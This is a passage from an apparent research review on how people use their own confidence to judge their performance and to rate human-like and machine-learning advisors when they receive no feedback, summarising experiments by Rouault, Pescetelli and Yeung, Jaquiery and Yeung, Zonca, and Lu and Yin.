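Rouault and colleagues consider several ways feedback could affect choices without changing self-trust. People might simply prefer to bet on a task they have information about. If so, their preference for the task with feedback should be equally strong whether both tasks are easy or both are difficult, but in the second and third experiments it was stronger when both were easy. People might also avoid betting on a task because they are unsure how they did, rather than because they think they did badly. But participants also rated their ability lower on tasks without feedback, and these ratings involved no bet.

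People who get most answers right may favour a task with truthful feedback because it mostly tells them they are correct. This explanation is harder to dismiss. It would make the preference strongest on easy tasks, as the later experiments found. Rouault and colleagues reply that the first experiment showed no such pattern, but each person in it made only 12 choices, two for each pairing of tasks.

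In an experiment by Katyal and colleagues, a fictional auditor occasionally checked an answer and reported truthfully whether it was right. In some blocks the auditor checked mostly correct answers, and in others mostly errors. People were equally accurate in both, but they rated their overall performance much higher after the blocks with mostly good news. Partial feedback can therefore distort self-trust even when every report is true, as it might for an admissions officer who hears only about the students she let in.

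### How much an overall estimate adds

An average of calibrated confidence ratings should become more precise as cases accumulate. In Rouault and colleagues' second experiment, however, longer blocks of trials made people better at picking the easier of two tasks only when they received feedback. Without it, people may have settled on a favourite after a few trials and stopped updating. The evidence is thin, because longer blocks did not reliably help in the third experiment, even with feedback.

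Recent work also suggests that people lose information when they summarize several answers instead of judging each one. In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, Otomo and Kawachi (2026) asked 26 people to find a higher-contrast patch among six, without feedback. Participants rated their confidence for either one trial or five together, either before or after doing them. Ratings given afterwards tracked changes in a person's accuracy, more closely for single trials than for groups of five. Ratings given beforehand did not track these changes significantly. In all four conditions, people who were more confident on average were also more accurate on average.

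In a much larger sample of about 3,400 people, *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports a correlation of only 0.03 between people's accuracy and their ratings of whole rounds, though confidence in single answers did correlate with accuracy. People who had seen easier dots gave slightly higher overall ratings. Difficulty differed from person to person, as it does when a program adjusts a task to equalize accuracy. If a program did that here, accuracy varied little between people, which could explain the weak correlation with overall ratings.

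### Confidence in place of reward

So far confidence has only told people how they did. It could also help them improve. In standard models of learning from reward, a person keeps a running average of past rewards and compares each new reward with it. A better reward than expected strengthens whatever led to the choice, and a worse one weakens it. Several researchers have proposed that confidence can take the place of the reward when no feedback arrives. The process has four steps:

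1. The person answers and feels some confidence, *c*.
2. She compares it with her expected confidence, *m*, a running average of earlier ratings. The difference, *c* − *m*, is the confidence prediction error.
3. If the error is positive, the connections or preferences that produced the answer grow stronger. If it is negative, they grow weaker.
4. She moves the average towards the new rating: *m* becomes *m* + *α*(*c* − *m*), where *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

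Suppose a participant's average confidence is 0.60 and she is 0.80 sure of an answer. The error is +0.20, so she reinforces whatever produced the answer. With a learning rate of 0.5, her average rises to 0.70. If she is 0.65 sure of the next answer, the error is −0.05, although the same rating would have given an error of +0.05 one trial earlier.

This kind of learning needs metacognitive sensitivity but not calibration, because only the difference between a confidence rating and the person's average matters. Radiologist A, who was 70% sure of every image, would never get a signal. Radiologist B, who was 100% sure when right and 99% sure when wrong, would get a small positive signal after each correct answer and a small negative one after each error. Adding ten points to all of someone's ratings would change nothing once the average had risen by the same amount.

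In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to perceptual learning, the improvement that comes from practising a difficult visual judgment. They analysed data from 29 women who judged which way a faint striped patch tilted. Participants practised in a brain scanner for nine runs of 48 trials without being told whether they were right. They rated their confidence before giving each answer, so that the answer could not influence the rating. In half of the trials, a program adjusted the contrast of the patch to hold accuracy near 80%. The contrast participants needed to maintain that accuracy fell from 8.6% in the first run to 7.7% in the last. They improved on tilts around the axis they had practised (vertical for some, horizontal for others) but not around the other axis, and the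 benefit was still detectable ten weeks later.

In the researchers' model, detectors for each direction of tilt connect to two decision units. The confidence prediction error strengthens or weakens these connections, and those that contributed most to the choice change most. In the fitted model, connections that carried useful information grew stronger over the training, and those that carried noise grew weaker. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to unexpected rewards, rose and fell with the confidence prediction error. People with a stronger response on the left side learned more (a correlation of 0.40), but the correlation on the right was weaker and not significant.

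These results fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because Guggenmos and colleagues fitted only this model and reported no comparison with others, such as one in which people improve through exposure alone. The estimated learning rate is also high. At the median of 0.53, the last three ratings make up about 90% of the running average. An average over so few ratings may work as a reference point for learning, but it would be a very unstable measure of self-trust.

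Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides (2024) compared models in *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals*. Their 23 participants judged the direction of moving dots and could bet on each answer, which doubled the points at stake. Participants saw the points they had won or lost on half of the trials, which were randomly mixed with the rest. After trials without this feedback, participants who had bet on an answer were more likely to repeat it when the same kind of stimulus returned, as if they had won the bet.

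The researchers fitted three models: one that learned only from feedback, one that used confidence when feedback was missing, and one that used confidence on every trial. The third model fitted best. Its score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower, was 82 points below that of the model without confidence and 32 below that of the model that used confidence only when feedback was missing. In this small sample, confidence seems to have influenced learning even when people could see the result.

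### Confidence that rises without evidence

Learning from one's own confidence could go wrong, since a person might reward herself for being sure. Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, looked for this in 64 participants who chose between symbols worth different amounts of money. Each of 11 blocks introduced five new symbols, which participants first learned about from scratch cards that revealed the winnings after each choice. In nine of the blocks, they then made 5 to 15 choices with the card covered, although the winnings still counted, before a final phase with feedback. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 10 on every choice.

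The proposed mechanism adds a multiple of the confidence prediction error to the value of the chosen symbol. Suppose a person's average confidence is 0.5 and she picks her favourite symbol with a confidence of 0.7. Because 0.7 is above her average, the symbol's value goes up. She will then be more confident the next time she picks it, and its value will go up again. This happens without her learning anything new about the symbol, and it would happen even if the symbol were a poor choice.

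During the phase without feedback, when the cards stayed covered, confidence rose (*p* = 0.002). Choices between the same two symbols tended to become more consistent, but not significantly so (*p* = 0.064). The share of participants who were perfectly consistent rose from 19% when pairs appeared for the second time to 64% when they appeared for the third. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because fewer pairs appeared a third time and it is easier to be perfectly consistent over fewer choices. Accuracy did not change significantly (*p* = 0.73). Overall, people did not rate the better symbols relatively higher after this phase than before it.

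Ptasczynski and colleagues compared six models of these choices. In the first, values stay fixed without feedback. In the second, a chosen symbol loses value because no reward appears, and in the third, it gains a constant amount each time it is chosen. In the fourth, its value changes with the confidence prediction error, measured against a separate confidence average for each symbol. The fifth uses one average for all symbols instead. In the sixth, which the researchers added afterwards, values stay fixed but people tend to repeat their choices. The fifth model fitted best. With a single average, confidence in a favourite symbol can stay above the average indefinitely, so the loop can continue.

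The better fit is not conclusive. All the models in which choices reinforce themselves predicted a rise in accuracy that didn't occur, though the rise predicted by the confidence models was at most about one percentage point over ten trials, probably too small to detect. Only the repetition model predicted flat accuracy, and it could not explain why confidence rose. Ptasczynski and colleagues say that the effects are subtle and could be false positives.

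The difference between the tasks plausibly explains why Guggenmos's participants improved without feedback and the scratch-card participants did not. Each striped patch contained new evidence about what a tilt looks like, and confidence could help participants separate the clear examples from the noise. Confidence could only strengthen what the scratch-card participants already believed, because a covered card contains no evidence about a symbol's value. A user who keeps seeing similar cases may be in either situation. If the cases give her no new evidence, her trust in herself will gradually rise without justification.

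*Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* reports a related effect within a single decision. When people judged again after a wrong first answer, they tended to stick with it if they had been confident and were more likely to correct it if they had been unsure.

### Who can learn without feedback

If confidence stands in for feedback, people with better metacognitive sensitivity should learn more from it. Hainguerlot and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the problem of judging an aid, using shapes to predict the answer to a dot task. Two of the three shapes were right 75% of the time, one predicting left and the other right, so each worked like a 75% accurate advisor that always gives the same advice. The third was uninformative. A person can discover this without feedback by noticing which answers she was sure of after each shape.

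The researchers measured sensitivity in a separate session of 512 trials, using metacognitive efficiency. This ratio compares how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it should, given their accuracy at the task, so a value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. The 35 people who identified all three shapes had an average efficiency of 0.97, against 0.76 for the other 30. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for memory and initial accuracy, both of which also helped people identify the shapes. Those who identified the shapes also used them, getting 80% of answers right when the shape suggested the right answer and 66% when it suggested the wrong one. The others got about 70% right in both cases.

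The design limits what the study can show about decision aids in two ways. The shape appeared before the dots, so participants who had begun to trust it no longer had an independent answer to check it against. Also, no participants learned the shapes with feedback, so those with high efficiency might have been better learners in general. Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2021), in *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, give some reason to suspect this. Their 40 participants learned to press a button after a set interval and saw their error every time. Even with this feedback, those whose confidence better matched the precision of their own predictions learned faster.

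The sensitivity of people's confidence also matters for self-trust. In Rouault and colleagues' third experiment, people with higher metacognitive efficiency were more likely to pick the easier of two tasks without feedback, with a correlation of 0.35. In their computer model, confidence was also more sensitive to the evidence in people who ranked their performances well.

But accurate confidence in single answers helps a person judge her overall performance only if she uses it. Katyal and colleagues found that people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident in single answers and rated their overall performance lower. High confidence in an answer raised their overall estimate less than it did for other people, while feedback affected their estimates normally. Such a person's self-trust would barely rise after a run of answers she was sure of, but it would rise if she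 were told they were correct.

### When people overestimate themselves and when they underestimate

Underestimation in these experiments may seem surprising, because psychologists have long known people to be overconfident. In *Perceptual metacognition and self-esteem*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) summarize earlier work on knowledge questions and memory tests and add their own results from a dot task. *The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback* studied typing, a routine skill, and found that many people overestimated their performance when they had no feedback, whether they typed well or badly.

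| Task | Confidence in single answers | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | too high | too low |
| Memory tests | too low | too low |
| Comparing dots | too low | too low |
| Typing | not reported | often too high |

The same person can thus be overconfident on each knowledge question and still underestimate her total. People may underestimate their totals because they count guesses as failures. On a test of 100 two-option questions, someone who knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 will get about 80 right, but if she counts only the answers she knew, she will say 60. Estimates of a user's self-trust may therefore be too high when researchers average her ratings for each question and too low when they ask her how she did overall.

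Whether people are overconfident or underconfident also depends on the difficulty of the task. In Rouault and colleagues' third experiment, confidence averaged 0.82 on easy tasks and 0.76 on difficult ones. If accuracy was similar to that in their first experiment (85% on easy tasks and 67% on difficult ones), people were a little underconfident on the easy tasks and clearly overconfident on the difficult ones. When confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, it tends to be too low on easy cases and too high on hard ones, and averaging over a mixture of cases can hide both errors.

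The 35 people in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment also underestimated themselves more on easy trials, though they did so on difficult ones too. In a second experiment, people with low self-esteem underestimated their overall performance by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with high self-esteem by about 0.11. The size of these errors depends on how one interprets the ratings. Participants rated each answer on six steps from "definitely wrong" to "definitely right", and the scoring in effect treats these as evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. "Probably right" therefore counts as 80%, and someone who chose it when she was 90% sure would count as underconfident. Participants rated their overall performance from "terrible" to "excellent", and someone who gives herself six out of ten is not necessarily claiming that 60% of her answers were correct.

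The typists may have overestimated their performance because they didn't know what counted as a normal score, even if they had a fair sense of their own typing. Telling people how others had performed improved their predictions as much as telling them how they had performed themselves. Other people's results might be easier to get for a user who lacks feedback on her own cases.

Adjusting for people's overall level of confidence does not help when higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they felt most confident. Many started with mistaken ideas about the style and readability of AI writing, and a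 text that closely fits a mistaken idea will lead to a confident wrong answer. In tasks with dots, stronger evidence usually points to the right answer, so accuracy rises with confidence. A user who judged an AI detector by her most confident answers in the Czech task could rate it lower for answering correctly. Participants who learned the correct answer after each pair became more accurate, and their most confident answers were largely no longer their least accurate.

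## Experiments with simulated advisors of known accuracy

People without feedback can rank their own performances fairly well from how confident they felt. To judge an advisor in the same way, they must also consider how often the advisor agrees with them. Experimenters can test whether people do this by programming advisors whose accuracy they control. Pescetelli and Yeung ran three such experiments with their dot-comparison task, in which a program kept each participant's own accuracy near 71%. In each experiment, about half the participants got feedback on every trial and the others did not. The advisors appeared as photographs with recorded voices, so participants may have treated them more like people than like software.

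### Telling accurate advisors from inaccurate ones

In the first experiment, 46 people received advice 100 times from each of four advisors. Two advisors were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%, and their errors were independent of the participant's. Each advisor sounded sure on half of the trials ("I'm sure it was on the left") and unsure on the rest ("I think it was on the left"). One of the 80% advisors and one of the 60% advisors were always right when they sounded sure. The other two were no more accurate when they sounded sure than when they sounded unsure. Pescetelli and Yeung call the first pair calibrated, but the property they varied is closer to metacognitive sensitivity.

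The last two columns of this table show how often each advisor would agree with a participant who is right 70% of the time.

| Advisor | Right when sure | Right when unsure | Agrees when sure | Agrees when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, sensitive | 100% | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| 80% accurate, not sensitive | 80% | 80% | 62% | 62% |
| 60% accurate, sensitive | 100% | 20% | 70% | 38% |
| 60% accurate, not sensitive | 60% | 60% | 54% | 54% |

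A participant without feedback could therefore notice that the accurate advisors agreed with her more often overall, and that the sensitive advisors agreed with her more often when they sounded sure.

Pescetelli and Yeung combined participants' ratings of each advisor into a single score. They also measured each advisor's influence, which is how much participants' confidence rose when the advisor agreed plus how much it fell when the advisor disagreed. Without feedback, the accurate and the sensitive advisors had significantly more influence than the others. Their ratings were also higher, but not significantly (*p* = 0.07 for accuracy and 0.05 for sensitivity). With feedback, all four differences were significant. The separate influence results for the two groups come from their 2019 preprint, since the accepted version summarizes them together.

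The effects of accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between people with and without feedback. This doesn't show that the two groups learned equally well, because a comparison with 23 people in each group could easily have missed a large difference. If an advisor's accuracy had affected only the people with feedback, and by the amount observed in that group, the comparison would have been significant only about half the time. The group without feedback also had the help of seeing their own percentage correct after each block.

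The experiment shows that people can tell better advisors from worse ones without learning who was right. They may not have used their confidence to do it, because a participant who only counted agreements would have preferred the same advisors.

### Advisors who share the user's mistakes

In the second experiment, with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy by setting how often each advisor agreed with a participant's right answers and, separately, with their wrong ones. A participant could expect to be right in seven of every ten trials.

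| Advisor's accuracy | Agreement rate | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 |
| 80% | 60% | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 |
| 60% | 80% | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 |
| 60% | 60% | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 |

The advisor in the third row is the dangerous one because it repeats 2.5 of the participant's three mistakes, whereas an independent advisor with 60% accuracy would repeat 1.2. In principle, a participant could have become suspicious, because two of these advisors agreed with her on 80% of trials, and even a flawless independent advisor would have agreed on only 70%.

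Without feedback, participants rated the agreeing advisors much more highly (*p* < 0.001), and an advisor's accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. With feedback, accuracy had the largest effect. This time, the effect of accuracy differed significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.005). As the theory predicts, people who lack feedback will thus tend to think well of an advisor who shares their blind spots.

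The results for influence were less clear. Without feedback, agreeing advisors again had more influence (*p* = 0.007). Accurate advisors also seemed to have slightly more influence than inaccurate ones, and Pescetelli and Yeung report this effect as significant (*p* = 0.05). But their test statistic, 4.09, corresponds to a *p* of about 0.055, and in the first experiment they treated an almost identical statistic, 4.03, as not significant. There is therefore only borderline evidence that people without feedback could still detect accuracy when agreement was equal. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that ratings and influence differed because participants who have to rate advisors rely on the most obvious difference between them, here agreement.

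Some of the preference for agreement may have nothing to do with estimating accuracy. In this experiment and the next, one of the four ratings that made up the score was how much participants liked the advisor, and people may like those who agree with them. Agreement also raised ratings and influence among participants who received feedback on every trial and so did not need a substitute for it.

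People seem to have formed a lasting opinion of each advisor, rather than just resisting advice that contradicted them. Advisors who usually agreed with them had more influence than advisors who usually disagreed, both on trials where the advisor agreed and on trials where the advisor disagreed.

### Agreement with confident answers

Most of these results could be explained by participants counting how often each advisor agreed with them. So in the third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung tried to keep agreement and accuracy equal across advisors and varied only when each advisor agreed. They tested 50 people and analysed 48, of whom 23 received no feedback. Each participant encountered three advisors, 120 times each. The program sorted each participant's trials by confidence into the lowest 30%, the middle 40% and the highest 30%.

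| Participant's answer | Bias-sharing advisor agrees | Unbiased advisor agrees | Anti-bias advisor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, low confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Right, middling confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right, high confidence | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The advisors' names are somewhat misleading, because all three, including the bias-sharing advisor, repeated the participant's mistakes equally often. This experiment tested whether people give more weight to agreement with their confident answers. Only the second experiment tested what happens when an advisor shares people's mistakes.

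All three advisors were designed to be right on 70% of trials and to agree with the participant on 58%. (Pescetelli and Yeung also give the agreement rate as 70%, but that is the rate only for trials the participant got right.) The advisors are not exactly matched if people are more often right when they are confident. Suppose a participant is right on 85% of her most confident trials and 55% of her least confident ones. The bias-sharing advisor would then agree with her about two percentage points more often than the anti-bias advisor, and would be about two points more accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung found no significant difference in how often the advisors actually agreed with participants, so the mismatch probably had little effect on the results.

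The anti-bias advisor was the most useful of the three, because support for a right answer helps most when the participant is unsure of it. In a simulation with an ideal observer, this advisor's answers carried about 7% more information than those of the other two. Participants who received feedback seemed to notice the difference, rating the anti-bias advisor highest and the bias-sharing advisor lowest, although the advisors were about equally accurate.

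People without feedback rated the bias-sharing advisor highest and were most influenced by it. The effect of advisor type differed significantly between the two groups for ratings (*p* = 0.002) and influence (*p* = 0.01). This is the best evidence in the three experiments that people without feedback use their confidence to judge advisors, since simple counting would give them little reason to prefer one advisor over another.

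The detailed results fit less well with the idea that people give more weight to agreement with confident answers. If they do, the bias-sharing and anti-bias advisors should differ most in ratings and influence, with the unbiased advisor in between. But without feedback, the difference between those two was not significant on either measure, even on a one-tailed test for a difference in the predicted direction only (*p* = 0.07 in both cases). The significant differences were between the bias-sharing and unbiased advisors, and the unbiased advisor came last on both measures. Pescetelli and Yeung speculate that an advisor seems less expert if its agreement never varies with the participant's confidence. With 23 participants, the order of the anti-bias and unbiased advisors may also be due to chance.

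### How well the models fit

Pescetelli and Yeung ran three simple models on the participants' trials to see what each strategy would lead to. The accuracy model counts how often an advisor was right, so it needs feedback. The consensus model counts how often the advisor agreed with the participant. The confidence model averages the confidence-based credits described earlier. In the first experiment, all three models also gave more weight to advice given with more confidence.

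| Experiment | Accuracy model favours | Consensus model favours | Confidence model favours | People without feedback favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accurate and sensitive advisors | the same | the same | the same, clearly only in influence |
| 2 | accurate advisors | agreeing advisors | agreeing advisors and, slightly, accurate ones | agreeing advisors; accurate ones perhaps in influence |
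| 3 | none | none | bias-sharing over anti-bias | bias-sharing, with the unbiased advisor last |

The confidence model can detect accuracy in the second experiment because a more accurate advisor agrees more often with right answers, and people are usually more confident when they are right. But the effect is small. Suppose a participant's confidence averages 0.80 when she is right and 0.72 when she is wrong, as in Rouault and colleagues' dot task. If two advisors each agree with her on 80% of trials but one is 80% accurate and the other 60%, their average credits will differ by only 0.016. If two equally accurate advisors agree with her on 80% and 60% of trials, their average credits will differ by 0.104. Even people who followed the model's rule perfectly would therefore judge these advisors mostly by how often the advisors agreed with them, so participants who did the same may still have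 been using their confidence.

The design of the third experiment implies that the confidence model should favour the bias-sharing advisor, then the unbiased one, then the anti-bias one. Pescetelli and Yeung's supplement describes the model's results inconsistently. It places the unbiased advisor slightly above the bias-sharing one, with no significant difference, but then states that the model gives the bias-sharing advisor the most trust. In both descriptions the model ranks the anti-bias advisor last, which the human participants did not do.

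Pescetelli and Yeung also compared the models trial by trial. They used each model's opinion of an advisor to predict how confident a participant would be after hearing the advice. Among participants who received no feedback, the confidence model's predictions correlated better with reported confidence (*p* = 0.009). The advantage was tiny, accounting for about half a percent of the variance in the correlations. The test's reported degrees of freedom also correspond to one group of 23 people measured three times, but each of the three experiments used a separate group.

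The preprint presents the models in the main text, and according to its abstract, a model with metacognitive insight explains key patterns in the data. The accepted version moves the models to the supplement and relies on them less, which suits the evidence better.

Both rules favour the bias-sharing advisor, so the experiments cannot show whether people average credits or follow something closer to the likelihood rule, which can rate an advisor above the user. Pescetelli and Yeung also never asked participants to estimate an advisor's percentage correct, or to say whether an advisor was better than they were. Whether the advisor is better is the more important judgment for someone deciding whether to defer to a decision aid.

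### What the rule would do in a network

Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated groups of agents that advise one another. On each of 1,000 rounds, every agent decides whether an event is an A or a B, consults another agent, revises its answer and updates its trust in that agent. Trust starts at 0.5 and changes according to

new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (credit − old trust).

An agent with feedback bases the credit on whether the other agent was right, but without feedback it has to estimate the credit from whether the two agree. If an agent is 90% sure, its trust in the other rises from 0.50 to 0.54 when they agree and falls to 0.46 when they disagree.

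When the agents were not biased towards A or B, the rule worked well without feedback. Agents trusted accurate agents more than inaccurate ones, though agents who were often wrong themselves were worse at telling the two apart. Giving less weight to advice from agents they trusted less also protected accurate agents from bad advice.

Next, Pescetelli and Yeung created two equally accurate groups of agents, one that expected mostly As and one that expected mostly Bs. Without feedback, agents came to trust their own group more than the other, because members of a group tended to make the same mistakes and so agreed more often. More frequent feedback or clearer evidence weakened the division. Random errors also weakened it, because they made agents disagree with their own group more often.

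In a last set of simulations, agents could revise their expectations after 500 rounds. If agents consulted others at random or often received feedback, both groups soon discovered that As and Bs were equally common. But if feedback was rare and agents preferred to consult those they trusted, the mistaken expectations survived. Each agent mostly heard from others who shared its expectation, and without feedback it treated its own final answer as correct.

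These results show what could happen if people used the rule, but not that people in real networks use it. Every agent follows the same simple rule and can consult any other agent. The groups also start with opposite prejudices, and the mistaken expectations last only if agents choose to consult those they trust. The three experiments did not test whether people choose their advisors this way, because participants had to hear whichever advisor appeared.

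### Choosing which advisor to hear

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine online experiments with 360 people in the final analysis. Participants first completed a block of trials with each of two simulated advisors. On each later trial, they gave their own initial answer and then chose which advisor to hear.

Three of the experiments used the dots task without feedback, with 60 learning trials per advisor. In the other six, participants answered questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, such as the first four-minute mile, usually with 15 learning trials per advisor. In three of those six, participants saw the correct answer during the learning phase. The table gives the average share of choices that went to the advisor named first.

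| Choice of advisor | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% (n.s.) | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% (n.s.) |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% (n.s.) | 49% (n.s.) | 83% |

Here "n.s." marks averages that did not differ significantly from an even split.

The dots results in the first two rows support the earlier experiments. Without feedback, people somewhat preferred the more accurate advisor. They also preferred the advisor who agreed with them more often when two advisors were equally accurate. The preference for accuracy was very unlikely to be strong, because the better advisor agreed with participants on about 63% of trials and the worse one on 54%, a difference of about five agreements in 60 trials. For roughly one participant in six, the worse advisor would by chance have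 agreed more often than the better one.

In the dates task, participants were right only 59% of the time, so the two agreement rates were even closer, at 55% and 52%. That difference amounts to about half an agreement over 15 trials, and people without feedback unsurprisingly failed to identify the better advisor. The theory predicts the same weakness in users who are often unsure. People with feedback could compare the advisors' answers with the truth and did much better.

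Participants who received no feedback showed no average preference between an accurate advisor and an agreeing one in either the dots or the dates task, which was the least expected result. Some always chose the accurate advisor, some always chose the agreeing one, and the rest were spread between these extremes. In the dots task, the accurate advisor was right on 80% of trials and agreed with participants on about 63%, while the agreeing advisor was right on about 63% and agreed on 80%. The accurate advisor was more useful, since participants' accuracy rose by five percentage points after its advice and fell by one point after the agreeing advisor's. Participants who received feedback faced a similar choice in the dates task and overwhelmingly chose the accurate advisor.

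Both the consensus model and the confidence model predict that people without feedback will choose the agreeing advisor in the dots task. The two advisors were equally likely to agree with a participant's right answers, but the agreeing advisor supported 80% of the wrong answers and the accurate one only 20%. In both models, an advisor gets at least as much credit for agreeing as for disagreeing, so the agreeing advisor must be rated higher. The results therefore count against both models as general accounts of how people choose.

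Jaquiery and Yeung offer several explanations. People may have become suspicious of an advisor who agreed with them even when they were very unsure. That would be sensible, because an independent advisor should agree more often with confident answers than with guesses, but the agreeing advisor supported 80% of a participant's answers regardless of confidence. Some people may also have wanted accuracy and others agreement, so their preferences cancelled out. The wide spread of choices here suggests real preferences, since most people's choices in the other dots experiments stayed close to an even split. But people may also develop arbitrary preferences when they can't tell which advisor is better. Each person took part in only one experiment, so nobody knows whether the same people would choose agreement again.

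In the dates task, the evidence for no average preference is somewhat stronger than a non-significant result usually provides, because Jaquiery and Yeung kept recruiting until the data favoured either a preference or no preference by at least three to one. But only 29 people made this choice without feedback, and the average share for the agreeing advisor could plausibly lie between 39% and 64%. It is also uncertain whether feedback removes the preference for agreement. People chose the agreeing advisor 63% of the time without feedback and 52% with it, but the difference between these two experiments was not significant (*p* = 0.14).

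The nine experiments provide little evidence about confidence itself. Jaquiery and Yeung varied how often advisors agreed and how often they were right, but did not make agreement depend directly on a participant's confidence. They also excluded 52 people, roughly a quarter of those who took part in the dots experiments, because their confidence ratings were too bunched up or lopsided. Someone whose confidence hardly varies, like radiologist A, has the least to gain from weighting agreement by confidence, so the remaining participants may have been better able than most people to learn without feedback.

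### Knowing who is better and acting on it

A correct opinion of an advisor helps people only if they act on it. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested this with 89 people who judged the direction of moving dots and received advice from seven artificial advisors. Everyone got feedback on every trial, so the study shows how much of the difficulty remains when people have feedback, but does not test learning without it.

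In the first of two experiments, 46 people had to work out from the feedback how good each of two advisers was. They could tell which was better, but they rated the one that was 20 percentage points more accurate than they were as only about 10 points better, and the one that was 20 points less accurate as only about 6 points worse. In the second experiment, 43 people also saw their own accuracy and the adviser's before each block.

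Zonca and colleagues compared people's final answers with those of a statistical model that made the best use of the same information. With the more accurate adviser, participants in the first experiment improved by 16 points but fell 12 points short of the model. In the second experiment they fell 10 points short, and across all advisers, being told the figures did not significantly improve how well people weighted advice. On average, participants moved only 35% or 36% of the way towards an adviser's answer. Moving halfway would have been about right, since the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants.

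A user who worked out an aid's accuracy from her own confidence would know, at best, what participants in the second experiment were told, and she might still rely too little on a better aid. So when people without feedback use an advisor poorly, they have not necessarily misjudged its accuracy.

Feedback did not eliminate overconfidence either. In the first experiment, participants' confidence averaged 69%, but only 46% of their first answers were right. When Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy in the second experiment, the gap was smaller but still large, at 63% against 47%. Participants' overall estimates were closer to their true accuracy. After each block of the first experiment, they put their accuracy at 55% on average, which was nine points too high instead of 23. In this task, asking people how they did overall gave a better measure of self-trust than averaging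 their confidence ratings.

Zonca and colleagues found that people made worse use of advice if they were more overconfident or had lower metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that their confidence distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers. The link with metacognitive sensitivity remained after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. These are correlations, but they suggest that people whose confidence is the poorest substitute for feedback may also make the worst use of advice when they have feedback.

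An advisor's displays of confidence can also mislead people. Participants gave more weight to advisors who sounded more confident on average, even when those advisors were no more accurate, and even after seeing the true figures. Pescetelli and Yeung avoided this problem by making all their advisors sound sure equally often. A decision aid that always sounds sure could gain more influence than its accuracy or its agreement with the user would justify.

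## Experiments with machine learning models and AI assistants

Pescetelli and Yeung's advisors had human faces and voices, so the results may not carry over to software. Lu and Yin (2021) ran the first direct test with a machine learning model in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict the outcomes of real speed dates. Each case listed 22 facts about one person and their date, such as their ages and how attractive the person had found the date. Participants predicted whether the person wanted to meet the date again, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer.

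The researchers set the model's predictions by hand to control how often it agreed with people. To find out what people would answer, they first ran a pilot study in which 315 people made predictions on 214 cases and rated their confidence. They called the quarter of cases with the highest average confidence "high confidence" and the quarter with the lowest "low confidence". A given person in the main experiments might have been more or less confident about a case than the pilot participants were on average.

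### Varying agreement while accuracy stays the same

In the first experiment, 301 people worked through 20 high-confidence cases and then 10 low-confidence ones, without any feedback. The majority answer was right on 14 of the first 20 cases. Each participant saw one of three models, each of which was also right on 14.

| Model | Agrees with the usual answer | When that answer is right | When that answer is wrong |
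|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 100% | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 |
| Medium agreement | 70% | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 |
| Low agreement | 40% | 8 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

On the last ten cases, the three models made identical predictions, so any difference in reliance had to come from what participants had seen before. Lu and Yin measured how often participants' final answers matched the model's, and how often participants who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Both measures were higher after the high-agreement model than after the low-agreement one, by 0.34 and 0.49 standard deviations. Reliance rose with earlier agreement whether the model's advice on the later case was right or wrong. Participants also thought a model was more accurate if it had agreed with them more.

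Participants therefore relied most on the high-agreement model, which could help them least because it repeated all six common mistakes and so could not correct any of them. The low-agreement model was right in all six of those cases, so in each of the 20 cases either it or the usual answer was correct.

The agreement formula would have misled participants in the same way. In practice, they agreed with the three models on 45%, 67% and 90% of the first 20 cases. A participant who was 90% sure of every answer and assumed that her errors were independent of the model's would have estimated the models' accuracy at about 43%, 72% and 100%. Her confidence would have been too high, because the usual answers were right only 70% of the time, and her assumption of independence would have been wrong, because the designers had chosen whether the models' errors overlapped with participants' usual errors.

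This experiment can't show whether people gave more weight to agreement on cases they were sure about. All 20 early cases were high-confidence, so a participant who just counted agreements would have behaved the same way.

### Telling people how accurate the model was

In the second experiment, 466 new participants saw the same cases, but after the first 20 they learned the model's overall accuracy on those cases. The experiment crossed two levels of accuracy (50% and 80%) with two rates of agreement with the usual answers (also 50% and 80%). On the last ten cases, participants relied more on the model if its accuracy had been 80%, by 0.39 and 0.32 standard deviations on the two measures. The model's earlier rate of agreement with the usual answers no longer had a significant effect overall.

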